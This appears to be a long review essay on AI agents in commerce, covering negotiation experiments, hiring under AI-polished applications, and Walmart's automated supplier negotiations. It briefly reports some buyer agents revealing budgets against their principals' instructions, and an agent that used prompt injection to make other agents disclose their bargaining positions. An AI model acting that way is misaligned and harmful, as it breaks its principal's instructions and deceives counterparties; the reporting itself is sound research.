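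A generous budget caused a different problem, because buyers' agents tended to accept any offer within it. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and then paid more than the retail price. A principal could limit this by telling the agent a lower budget, but someone who lets an agent see their bank balance may not think of it.

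### Whether agents sell better than they buy

Even two copies of the same model may not bargain as equals. In *AgenticPay*, Liu, Gu and Song (2026) had five models negotiate over things ranging from used phones to businesses. Each side knew only its own reservation price. In one part of the study, the models bargained against one another, both as buyers and as sellers.

A side's score for a completed deal was d × (45 + 55r), where r is its share of the surplus and d starts at 1 and falls by 1% with each extra round. A side that gets none of the surplus still scores close to 45, so the scores make differences in surplus share look smaller than they are.

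| Model | Score as seller | Score as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 52.7 |

In deals that took about four rounds, which was typical for the leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 got about three-quarters of the surplus as a seller and a quarter as a buyer. That gap is much larger than any difference between the three leading models in the same role. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from text that contains more persuasive selling than advice on how to buy.

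When one buyer could choose among several sellers, the buyer's score fell slightly for each of the three leading models, from 62.9 to 60.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, even though competition among sellers should help buyers. A person with three quotes would normally use the lowest to push down the others. If agents don't do this, having more sellers protects the buyers they represent less than economists would expect.

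The advantage to sellers may not be general, however. A later version of the benchmark used newer models and contracts that covered more than price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.4 as a buyer and 37.9 as a seller, GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat better as a seller. Both the models and the tasks had changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The simulated double auction favoured sellers with two models and slightly favoured buyers with a third. In Project Deal, a better model was worth about the same to buyers as to sellers.

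The studies also disagree about whether a weak agent hurts buyers or sellers more. In *AgenticPay*, Qwen3-14B sold almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but was by far the worst buyer, while Zhu and colleagues found that weak agents cost sellers more than buyers. This matters where households buy and firms sell, because a general advantage to sellers would move money from households to firms even if everyone used the same model.

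### Whether instructions matter

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify those who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These participants' items were not significantly more likely to sell. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for asking prices, the difference in sale price was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was also not significant.

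Two other experiments found that instructions matter a lot. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertive and competitive tactics).

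Warm agents reached more deals, which earned them more points overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, where there were several terms to trade off. But they got less than other agents from the deals they reached. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that in the published version of the study, which covers more than 180,000 negotiations, aggressive agents were also more likely to end without a deal. Since people wrote their own instructions, the warm agents may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful.

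The agent that claimed the most value was designed to use disguised commands (*prompt injection*), rather than tone, to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. The dishonest businesses in the restaurant experiment used similar commands. The agent's counterparts rated it among the worst 4% to negotiate with. The best all-round agent had instructions to reason privately and at length about its goals, its limits and the other side before making an offer. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

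*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) studied how differences between people carry over to their agents. Participants wrote two sets of instructions, one for buying a used Toyota Camry and one for selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had a $4,000 surplus to divide. Everyone had the same information and goal, and earned a bonus in proportion to the surplus their agents won. They could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

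Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. A statistical summary of each prompt's text explained 63% of the variation between agents' results, while the writers' measured traits, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the skill of telling an agent what one wants "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

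eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulated customers, gives further details. About 35% of deals between people split the surplus equally, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. When people bargained in person, women did worse than men as sellers, but women's agents sold better than men's. The agents didn't know who had written their instructions, so the difference must have come from what people wrote.

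### Why the studies disagree about instructions

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measured instructions. Anthropic classified people as aggressive or not aggressive based on a short chat. Imas and colleagues used the full text of plans that people were paid to write and could test. A good plan might specify an opening offer, how fast to concede and when to walk away. An agent told only to be tough has to decide these things itself, and two such agents using the same model would probably decide in much the same way.

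In Project Deal, Claude also interviewed the participants, so everyone answered similar questions whether or not they knew how to instruct a model. This probably reduced the effect of differences in machine fluency. If so, it's good news, because an agent that asks the right questions can help its principal instruct it.

The asking prices were also part of the instructions people gave their agents. People who wanted aggressive bargaining set higher prices and sold for about $6 more. Adjusting for the asking price is the right way to test whether an aggressive tone helps. But if being a tough principal includes naming a higher price, the adjustment removes one of the ways differences between people affect the outcome. Some of those sellers may also have had better goods, and comparing different people's belongings can't rule that out.

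The project was also too small to show that instructions have no effect. Aggressive buyers could have paid anything from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more than other buyers, by a rough calculation from the published p-value. A $3.30 saving would be larger than the $2.45 saving from using Opus. So Project Deal doesn't establish that the model matters more than the instructions, although Anthropic reads its results that way.

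The 63% figure is also limited, because the agents it describes had the same goal and the same goods to trade and, according to eLLMo, ran on the same model, so little except their instructions could make their results differ. If everyone had used the same instructions with different models, the model would have explained most of the variation instead. In slides about the study, Imas does say that better models made "not much of a difference", which conflicts more directly with Project Deal. The results may differ because a detailed plan leaves a better model fewer decisions to improve. It may also be that negotiating over a single car, with a known $4,000 to divide, leaves less room for skill than a market with hundreds of items, where an agent must also find a partner.

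*AgenticPay* gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, different personalities, which helps separate their effect from that of model strength. When a "busy professional" buyer faced an aggressive seller, the overall deal score was 44.1 out of 100. The score rewards an even split, and a completed deal scores this low only if one side takes nearly all of the surplus. A "budget-conscious" buyer facing the same aggressive seller scored 92.7, which means the split was nearly even. Liu and colleagues think that the busy buyers gave in too early. A principal who tells an agent that they have little time may therefore get a much worse deal, even with a strong model.

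An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning both the model and the instructions for the same set of goods. It would show whether good instructions can make up for a weaker model, or whether only strong models can use them well.

### Would the gap last if strong models were cheap?

Anthropic asks whether better agents will reinforce existing inequalities. That would require people who already have less to keep ending up with worse agents. None of these experiments could show this pattern. Project Deal assigned models at random and lasted a week.

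The price of a strong model is probably not the main obstacle to using one. Someone who bought 20 second-hand items a year at Project Deal's prices would lose about $49 by using Haiku instead of Opus. Paying 2% more for a $20,000 car costs $400, far more than running even an expensive model for one short negotiation. So the people with the most to lose on a purchase have the best reason to pay for a stronger agent, if they know it would help.

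Cheap access might still leave a gap if the best model keeps changing. Households could get last year's best model for free while large firms use this year's, and the firms would keep their advantage even as everyone's agents improved. How much this matters depends on whether a stronger agent still gets a better price once both agents are good. In *AgenticPay*, the three leading models were within three points of one another in each role, which suggests that the gains level off. Project Deal suggests otherwise, since Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came from the same generation and still got different prices.

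Other advantages don't depend on access to the model. A large seller can test instructions on thousands of customers and may know what similar customers paid, while a household buys a car only every few years. Some people would instruct their agents better than others, but good instructions are easy to copy, and a company that supplies agents could build them in. Bargaining position would still depend on personal circumstances, such as how long someone can wait and what else they would accept, so people who urgently need a deal would be in a weak position even with the best agent.

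I would expect cheap access to remove most of the gap between individual buyers but less of the gap between households and firms.

Even that depends on people switching to a better agent when one is available, and they may not switch if they never notice that the weaker one gets them worse deals.

Records of real purchases over a year or more would decide the question. They should show which model each side used, its instructions and limits, the principal's income, the price others paid for the same good, and the negotiations that ended without a deal. Marketplaces and the companies that supply agents could collect most of this. The fear of lasting inequality would be well founded if the same low-income buyers kept paying more after strong models had become free. If the gap instead closed within months of each new release, late adopters would be only temporarily worse off.

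Two experiments would help explain the result. A marketplace could upgrade the agents of randomly chosen users and track what those users pay as other people upgrade too. It could also tell randomly chosen users what similar buyers had paid and see whether they change their agent or instructions. If they do, publishing prices might help people with weak agents more than giving them a better model would.

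## Can employers still pick out good applicants?

Employers who expect applicants to polish their applications with AI can demand a higher standard, or they can trust applications less and look at something else. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules when the people being judged spend money or effort to change their observable features and get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that pupils whose parents own many books do better. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread.

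In the formal game, the employer first publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if it accepts someone with features x and −1 if it rejects them. An applicant whose real features are x then submits the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, so an applicant will change their features only if c(x, y) is less than 2. If h(x) is the right decision about the applicant and Δ(x) is what the applicant submits, the employer wants the rule that maximises the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)).

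### Raising the cutoff

Suppose the honest applications of 100 people would have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people who score 60 or more are qualified. Applicants can raise their scores, but each added point costs them 1 and the job is worth 10 to them, so nobody adds more than ten points. If the cutoff is 60, everyone above 50 gets in, including ten unqualified people. The employer can keep them out by raising the cutoff to 70.

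| Cutoff | Unqualified people accepted | Total cost to qualified people | Average cost per qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0 | 50 | 1.25 |

If the cutoff is 60, the ten unqualified applicants spend a total of 50 on padding. Raising the cutoff to 70 makes them give up, but ten qualified applicants then spend a total of 50 on padding, and an applicant who scores 65 and refuses to pad doesn't get the job.

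*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution that becomes more accurate by anticipating manipulation always increases this burden. It therefore recommends weighing accuracy against the burden, which would usually mean a cutoff between the extremes, such as 65 here.

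Keeping the cutoff secret is not a reliable solution. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that when applicants have to estimate the rule from past decisions, secrecy can make the employer's decisions worse. In the example, a cutoff of 70 is accurate only because qualified people between 60 and 70 pad their applications. If they think the cutoff is still 60, they apply honestly and the employer rejects all ten.

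The theory assumes that applicants respond perfectly to the rule. In the example, if applicants know the cutoff is 70, nobody would submit an application that scores between 60 and 70. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that real responses often don't show such sharp jumps. People who send an AI-written letter within a minute of clicking a button aren't calculating exactly how many points they need, but an agent that adjusts each application to an employer's criteria might respond more like the theory assumes.

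### When some applicants can polish more than others

The higher cutoff works because everyone can add the same ten points. Suppose 100 more people apply with better AI tools. Each point costs them only 0.5, so they will add up to 20. At a cutoff of 70, ten unqualified people from this group get in. A cutoff of 80 keeps them out but rejects ten qualified people with ordinary tools. At 75, the employer makes five mistakes of each kind. Every cutoff misjudges at least ten people, because a score of 75 can come from a qualified person with ordinary tools or an unqualified person with better ones.

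Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) criticises earlier work for assuming that everyone can manipulate equally well. Milli and colleagues also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) use the term "muddled information" for what happens when people differ in their ability to game a measure. The employer can respond by giving the measure less weight. Suppose quality x has a standard deviation of 1, and the employer's rating of an applicant rises by w for each point of application quality. Applicants polish more when polish earns more, so someone with gaming ability g adds wg points and submits an application of quality x + wg. If x and g are unrelated, and g has variance V, the weight that best predicts x satisfies

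w = 1 / (1 + w²V)

If gaming ability has a standard deviation of 2, the weight is 0.5. It falls to 0.2 if the standard deviation is 10, and to 0.1 if it is 30.

The employer can do slightly better by committing in advance to a lower weight than the one that best fits the data. With a standard deviation of 2, a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5 discourages enough polishing to cut the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46. Frankel and Kartik (2022) proved that such underweighting is optimal for linear rules, and that the best weight shrinks to zero as gaming ability varies more.

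### Why employers may fall back on credentials

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Pengyu Qian and Sophie Yu extend this result to every possible hiring rule. In their model, an employer fills a fixed share of positions from a pool of applicants. The employer can see each applicant's *observable quality*, z, which summarises credentials and work history. It can't see *latent quality*, x, which covers everything else that matters for the job, or *manipulation ability*, θ, which makes it easier for applicants to look good without making them better workers.

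Each applicant submits a report r, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment, about their latent quality. Exaggerating carries a penalty of c((r − x)/θ), where c rises ever more steeply, but an honest or modest report carries none. Getting the job is worth 1 to the applicant. The employer announces in advance how likely it is to hire someone with each combination of z and r.

If the cost is ((r − x)/θ)², an applicant is willing to exaggerate by up to θ, where the cost reaches 1. So an applicant can meet any requirement up to x + θ, and the employer learns only whether this sum is large enough. Suppose latent quality runs from 0 to 1 and manipulation ability is spread evenly from 1 to 3. If the employer requires a report of 2.5, the best applicants pass 75% of the time and the worst 25%. If manipulation ability runs from 1 to 11 and the requirement is 6.5, the pass rates are 55% and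 45%. If it runs from 1 to 101, the two rates differ by at most one percentage point for any requirement in the middle of the range.

Qian and Yu prove that offering several requirements, each with a different chance of getting the job, can't help much either. Suppose two applicants have the same credentials, but one has better latent quality and the other has more manipulation ability. The second can always copy the first one's report, so no rule can give the first a much better chance unless copying is hard. The difference in their chances is at most c(gap in quality / gap in manipulation ability), where c is the cost function. If the gaps are 1 and 10 and c(x) = x², that limit is one percentage point.

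As applicants' ability to manipulate varies more widely, most pairs of applicants come to differ far more in that ability than in quality. The employer's best rule then selects almost exactly the people the employer would have chosen by credentials alone. Qian and Yu call this *strategic feature collapse*.

Employers lose the ability to pick out good applicants because some applicants can exaggerate more than others. If a new tool let everyone exaggerate by another 100 points, the employer could add 100 to its requirement and learn as much as before. So cheap, widely shared AI tools would be less of a problem for employers than tools that some people use much better than others.

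Even the best available rule may perform poorly. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, a worker's value is their rank by credentials, from 0 to 1, plus four times their latent quality, and the employer hires half the applicants. Hiring by credentials alone yields an average value of 1.375 per applicant in the pool. An employer who could also see latent quality would get about 1.76, so hiring by credentials loses more than a fifth of the possible value. The loss is large here because latent quality matters so much and credentials reveal nothing about it.

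Some evidence suggests that employers aren't simply falling back on credentials. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found that in online work exposed to AI, the extra demand for workers with strong education, experience and skills has fallen. AI may be helping less qualified people do the same work. Qian and Yu's theory can't capture this effect because it assumes that the value of a worker with given credentials is fixed.

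### A second route for people without strong credentials

Reports still have some value when manipulation ability has an upper limit. Suppose this ability ranges from 1 to 11 among people with the same modest credentials, and the employer requires a report of 11.75. Someone with a latent quality of 0.7 can't reach that score even with the best tools, because 0.7 + 11 is 11.7. Someone with a latent quality of 0.9 can, if their manipulation ability is at least 10.85. Everyone who passes therefore has a latent quality of at least 0.75.

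Qian and Yu build a *dual-track* rule on this idea. The employer directly hires applicants whose credentials are above a cutoff, without asking them for a report. Some applicants below the cutoff may qualify by meeting a very demanding report requirement. The employer raises the cutoff slightly to keep the number of hires the same.

As manipulation ability spreads out, this simple rule provably captures nearly all of the value that any rule could get from reports. Under some cost functions, the employer does better by adding an easier requirement that gives a smaller chance of the job. In one example, adding such a requirement with a 5/32 chance of the job raises the gain by at least 3.6%.

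The gain is small. Only 1.5% of people with a latent quality of 0.9 would pass the test above. In the example where credentials yield 1.375, reports add about 0.01/s when s, the spread of manipulation ability, is large. At s = 10, that is less than 0.1% of the total. The dual-track rule is more useful when applicants are more alike. In Qian and Yu's example of a market where the best manipulators are only twice as able as the worst, it picks out some people with weak credentials and high latent quality, much as the best rule they could find by computer does.

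In practice, an employer would struggle to set the requirement because it has to know how far the most skilled manipulators can go, and this changes with every new AI model. If the top of the range rose from 11 to 12 without the employer noticing, people with no latent quality could reach 11.75. The people who pass must also have nearly the best tools, so the second route would barely help a talented applicant who is bad at using AI.

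### Demanding work that changes no decision

Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the hires minus what applicants spend on manipulation. An employer has no direct reason to care about this spending, so it is indifferent between two rules that select the same people, even if one wastes a great deal of applicants' time.

Suppose better tools have raised everyone's manipulation ability to between 100 and 101, while latent quality still runs from 0 to 1. An employer chooses people by credentials but also requires a report of 100. Everyone it chooses can meet this requirement, so it hires exactly the people it would have hired without it. But meeting the requirement uses up between 96% and 100% of what the job is worth to them.

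Qian and Yu show that a burdensome reporting rule can be fully consistent with an employer's interests. They construct a market in which latent quality matters but never enough to change who should get the job. Requiring the report and asking for nothing are both optimal for the employer there, so dropping the report would make applicants much better off without hurting the employer.

The paper's model leaves out the work of reading applications. Employers whose staff have to read useless reports have a reason to stop asking for them. That reason mostly disappears when a language model does the reading, so pointless requirements may last longer when both sides use AI.

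### Giving every applicant the same polish

An employer could also try to reduce the differences in how well applicants can manipulate their resumes. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer run every resume through a language model, score both the submitted version and the new one, and use the higher score. Suppose the cutoff is 70, and two equally good applicants would each score 60 without a language model and 75 with one. If only one of them uses a model, an ordinary screener accepts that applicant and rejects the other. Under the proposed scheme, the employer's model raises the second applicant's score to 75 as well, so both are accepted.

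Cohen and colleagues study an employer who wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. They prove that the second ticket, the employer's own rewrite of each resume, makes hiring decisions both fairer and more accurate. If the employer repeats the rewriting many times, the results converge to a decision that does not depend on which tools the applicant had. They also tested the scheme on real resumes with an open-source screening tool. Another advantage is that the scheme would give every applicant prose that the screener rates highly.

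Qian and Yu's analysis suggests that the employer's rewriting could help because reports lose value when applicants differ in how well they can polish them. But rewriting can only improve the presentation of what is already in the resume. It can't offset the advantage of an applicant who uses AI to invent experience, and it can't restore what employers once learned from the effort people put into a letter.

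### Is skill with AI unrelated to skill at the job?

The collapse result depends on the assumption that, among people with the same credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality. Qian and Yu defend this assumption with the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a resume with AI does little to predict how well they operate.

Evidence from applications suggests that Qian and Yu's assumption is often wrong, though the results are mixed. Weaker writers gained most from AI in Cui and colleagues' data and in the Dutch cover-letter experiment, but experts from non-English-speaking countries gained more than novices in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment. Qian and Yu reply that such studies don't test their assumption directly. A weak writer may be an excellent programmer, and most of these studies don't compare people with the same credentials.

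If weaker workers gain more from AI, employers are probably no better off than Qian and Yu predict. Favouring the less polished reports wouldn't work for long, because anyone can easily write a bad report.

The assumption matters more if better workers are also better at using AI. Suppose the best applicants have a latent quality of 1 and a manipulation ability of 11, and the worst have 0 and 1. The best can reach 12 and the worst only 1, so the employer can easily tell them apart from their reports, and a wider spread in manipulation ability makes this even easier. This seems more realistic than the surgeon example for many office jobs. A programmer who gets excellent code out of a language model for a take-home assignment may do the same at work, so the employer should want to hire them.

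*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the measure, from improvement, which changes the quality the employer cares about. Qiu and colleagues similarly note that AI can help people learn as well as pretend. In their model, applicants become permanently indistinguishable only if AI's capability grows faster than its effect on learning.

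### Newcomers and cheap tests

Hiring by credentials is hardest on people who haven't had time to earn any. Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy study this problem in *Can Labor Markets Function in the Age of AI?* (2026). As Qian and Yu describe the model, an employer can use applicants' experience and noisy application materials to decide which of them to put through a costly evaluation. When AI makes the materials less informative, the employer relies more on experience and may reject newcomers who would have been good at the job. A fairly cheap test between the application and the full evaluation can restore these newcomers' chance of being hired.

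Suppose a full interview costs the employer 5 and reveals whether an applicant is good, and a good hire is worth 20. Half of experienced applicants are good, so interviewing one yields 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 on average. Only 20 of 100 newcomers are good, so interviewing one at random loses 1 on average.

Suppose that before AI, 16 of the good newcomers and 16 of the 80 weak ones wrote strong letters. The employer interviewed those 32 and hired the 16 good ones, earning 320 from the hires and spending 160 on interviews, for a profit of 160. Once everyone's letter is strong, the employer interviews no newcomers. If a test costs 0.5 per person and sorts people as well as the letters used to, the employer tests all 100, interviews 32 and makes a profit of 110. The test is worth using if it costs less than 1.6 per person.

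An employer may also undervalue newcomers because part of the benefit of trying them out goes to others. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and posted public reviews of their work, which substantially improved their later employment. Most of that gain went to the workers and their next employers. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studies the benefit an employer can keep, which is what it learns from interviewing applicants. Its algorithm therefore gives extra credit to applicants whose quality is uncertain. In data from a large company, the algorithm selected better candidates than the company's existing process did.

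Ashlagi and colleagues take the amount of information in application materials as given, while Qian and Yu let applicants respond to what the employer asks for. If applicants can also use AI on the intermediate test, the test could lose its value as cover letters did. A good test therefore has to be cheap for the employer to run but hard for an AI agent to take on the applicant's behalf.

*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies a cheap questionnaire used in Mexico. A hiring platform sends 42 questions about attitudes to work over WhatsApp and trains a separate prediction model for each firm, without using work history. Given one worker who stayed at the firm more than 90 days and one who left, each firm's model ranked the stayer higher at least 85% of the time. When applied to workers at the other firms, the same model did no better than chance.

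The platform measured this accuracy on people the firms had hired before using the questionnaire for screening, so those people had little reason to slant their answers. Applicants have more reason to, and a language model can easily guess how an ideal employee would reply. Differences between firms may protect the test, though. Some traits that raised predicted retention at one firm lowered it at another, so an applicant can't easily tell which answers a particular firm wants.

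### AI-led interviews

An interview is harder to fake than a questionnaire, and AI can make interviews cheap enough to offer to far more people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The experiment is covered in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

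AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12% and the number of people who started work by 18%. The number still in the job after 30 days rose by 17%, so people hired after AI interviews were about as likely as other hires to stay that long. The firm found more workers it considered acceptable in the same pool of applicants, but there is no sign that the average hire was better. When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer.

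This is strong evidence that an AI can conduct an interview as well as a recruiter. It is weaker evidence that AI interviewing helps newcomers, because the AI replaced an interview the firm already gave. *Better Together* (2025) addresses that question more directly by comparing an AI interview with ordinary resume screening. Each method sent 35 people to a final interview with recruiters who didn't know which method had chosen them. Five months later, almost 40% of those chosen with the AI interview listed a new job elsewhere, 17 percentage points more than those chosen by resume. Other employers evidently valued them too, though with only 70 people the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 points.

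Many applicants refuse to take such tests. In the same study, 75% dropped out when applying required an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. *Better Together* also reports an experiment by Hardy and colleagues (2026) with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. When applicants had to record answers for an AI to evaluate, about 53% fewer continued, and the effect was strongest among women and the most qualified applicants. If three-quarters of the newcomers in the example dropped out at random, the test would find four good workers instead of 16, and it would find even fewer if good workers were more likely to drop out.

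The dual-track rule suggests that an employer could remedy this by exempting people with strong credentials from the AI interview and offering it to everyone else as an extra chance. The exemption would keep the interview from driving away the applicants with the most alternatives, and the extra chance would encourage newcomers to stay. Nobody seems to have tried this in a field experiment.

### What would settle the question

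Nobody has measured how closely skill at producing applications with AI correlates with skill at the job among people with the same credentials. Researchers could have the same applicants write with and without AI, as Cowgill and colleagues did, and then measure their job performance. The employer would have to hire some of them at random, because otherwise the researchers would see only the performance of people who had already impressed the employer.

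Without data on how hires perform in the job, a study can't show whether employers still pick out good applicants. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tests a procedure in which two agents exchange information about a resume before the screening decision. The procedure changes which applicants pass the screening, but the resumes are invented, so there is no way to know whether the applicants it favours would be better workers.

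A trial registered in August, *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali 2026), comes closer. It randomly assigns some applicants to training in AI skills, separately assigns applications to AI-assisted or ordinary human screening, and then tracks how the people hired perform. If training improves applications but trained hires perform worse than untrained hires with similar applications, the improved applications are misleading employers. If trained hires perform just as well, using AI may be part of what makes them good at the job, and employers would have less reason to fall back on credentials.

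## Do agents bargain well for firms in procurement?

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to bargain with individually. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than better terms were worth. Walmart gave these negotiations to a chatbot from the software company Pactum.

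### What firms have deployed

In the pilot, the chatbot approached 100 small suppliers of things Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It reached a deal with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got an average of 35 more days to pay. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade event, quotes these results from *Harvard Business Review*.

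ASCM, a supply-chain association, gives later figures of 68% and 3%, and reports that the chatbot runs 2,000 negotiations at once. The rise from 64% to 68% doesn't show that the chatbot improved, because the 64% is a share of the suppliers Walmart invited and the 68% is a share of those that took part. Neither source compares these suppliers with similar ones that the chatbot did not negotiate with.

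Walmart's chatbot can concede only what the company has approved in advance, including on payment, termination and expanding the business relationship. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, a client using its current product sets the request and limits once for a group of suppliers, and the software then negotiates with each of them.

These first results, published by *Harvard Business Review* in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, come from an older kind of system. Chain Store Age reported that Pactum's analysts began each project by working out a "value function", a formula for what different terms are worth to the client, for the chatbot to use. Pactum has since added language models, apparently in a limited role. According to an *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted by Human Progress, the models study past purchases and identify vendors but don't write new clauses. The chatbot then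 sends a vendor perhaps three options to accept or refuse.

Firms also differ in how much they let the software decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system agrees terms for restocking cheap, frequently bought items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement.

The suppliers in Walmart's pilot were people. The *IEEE Spectrum* article describes bots on both sides as something that could happen soon. I found no published results from company negotiations in which both sides delegated, so the evidence on what happens when they do comes from experiments.

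### Price against delay and breakdown

Suppose a part is worth 100 to a buyer, the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 90, and the buyer can make only one offer. An offer of 90 always succeeds and earns the buyer 10. An offer of 60 earns 40 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of 20. So the buyer offers 60, and half the time loses a trade that would have created a surplus of 10.

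Few buyers can convincingly promise never to raise an offer. A supplier with a cost of 60 may wait if it expects an offer of 90 in the next round. If each round of delay reduces both sides' profit by 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to this supplier, so the buyer has to offer 87 for it to accept immediately. A supplier with a cost of 90 refuses 87 and accepts 90 in the next round. The buyer earns 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 11 on average.

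This is *screening*, in which one side makes offers that lead the other to reveal what it knows. It works better when delay sharply reduces profit. If each round of delay halved the profit, an opening offer of 75 would be enough and the buyer would average 15. If delay didn't reduce profit, the buyer would average 10, the same as by offering 90 at once. Agents that lose nothing by waiting may therefore make it harder for their principals to learn a supplier's costs.

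### A benchmark with hidden demand

In other negotiations, the buyer knows more than the seller. *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015) studies a buyer who knows whether demand is high or low and a seller who doesn't. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment until one accepts the other's offer.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu use this game to test language models. The product costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the seller considers the two averages equally likely. Unsold units are worthless. The equilibrium is easiest to follow when the buyer makes the first offer. Liang and Xu worked out this case because the original paper covers only games where the seller makes the first offer.

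Each unit costs 30 and sells for 60, so the best order is the one at which the last unit has a 50% chance of selling. That is 80 units when demand is high, with an expected surplus of 2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, with an expected surplus of 961.

If both sides knew demand, patience would determine the split. Let δ_B and δ_S be the fractions of profit that the buyer and seller keep after one round of delay. Let B be the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer proposes, and S the seller's share when the seller proposes. A proposer only has to offer what the other side could get by waiting, so

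B = 1 − δ_S·S and S = 1 − δ_B·B, which give B = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B·δ_S)

If both keep 0.9, the buyer gets about 53%. That is 1,137 when demand is high.

A buyer with high demand could pretend that demand is low and get the low-demand contract of 40 units for 1,655. It would sell all 40 for 2,400 and keep 745, which is less than the 1,137 it would earn by reporting its demand honestly.

An impatient buyer has more reason to lie about demand. If δ_B is 0.4, a high-demand buyer earns only 338 by being honest. The contract for low demand now costs 2,011, so the same buyer would earn 389 by claiming low demand. Since the seller knows this, a buyer whose demand really is low has to prove it by ordering less, about 38 units for 1,959. A high-demand buyer would earn 338 from that contract, no more than by being honest. The smaller order reduces the low-demand buyer's profit by only about 4. If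 the seller's δ is 0.9, the low-demand buyer needs to shrink the order only when δ_B is below about 0.55.

In the cases Liang and Xu tested, when the seller makes the first offer, it suits a buyer with high demand, who accepts. A buyer with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. Rational bargainers would take an average of 1.25 rounds across all the test conditions.

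### Nine models against the benchmark

Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, each model played both sides 240 times, with different levels of demand and patience and with either side opening. The agents knew all the rules and both sides' patience, could send messages with their offers, and had ten rounds to agree. Liang and Xu instructed them not to accept a loss.

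| Agents | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Deals with a loss for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | none |
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The agents were good at finding deals but slow to reach them. Net of the delay cost stated in their instructions, they realised 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% for the benchmark. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test because a round between two models takes seconds. The loss would be real if someone had to approve each offer or if the other side were a person who took days to reply.

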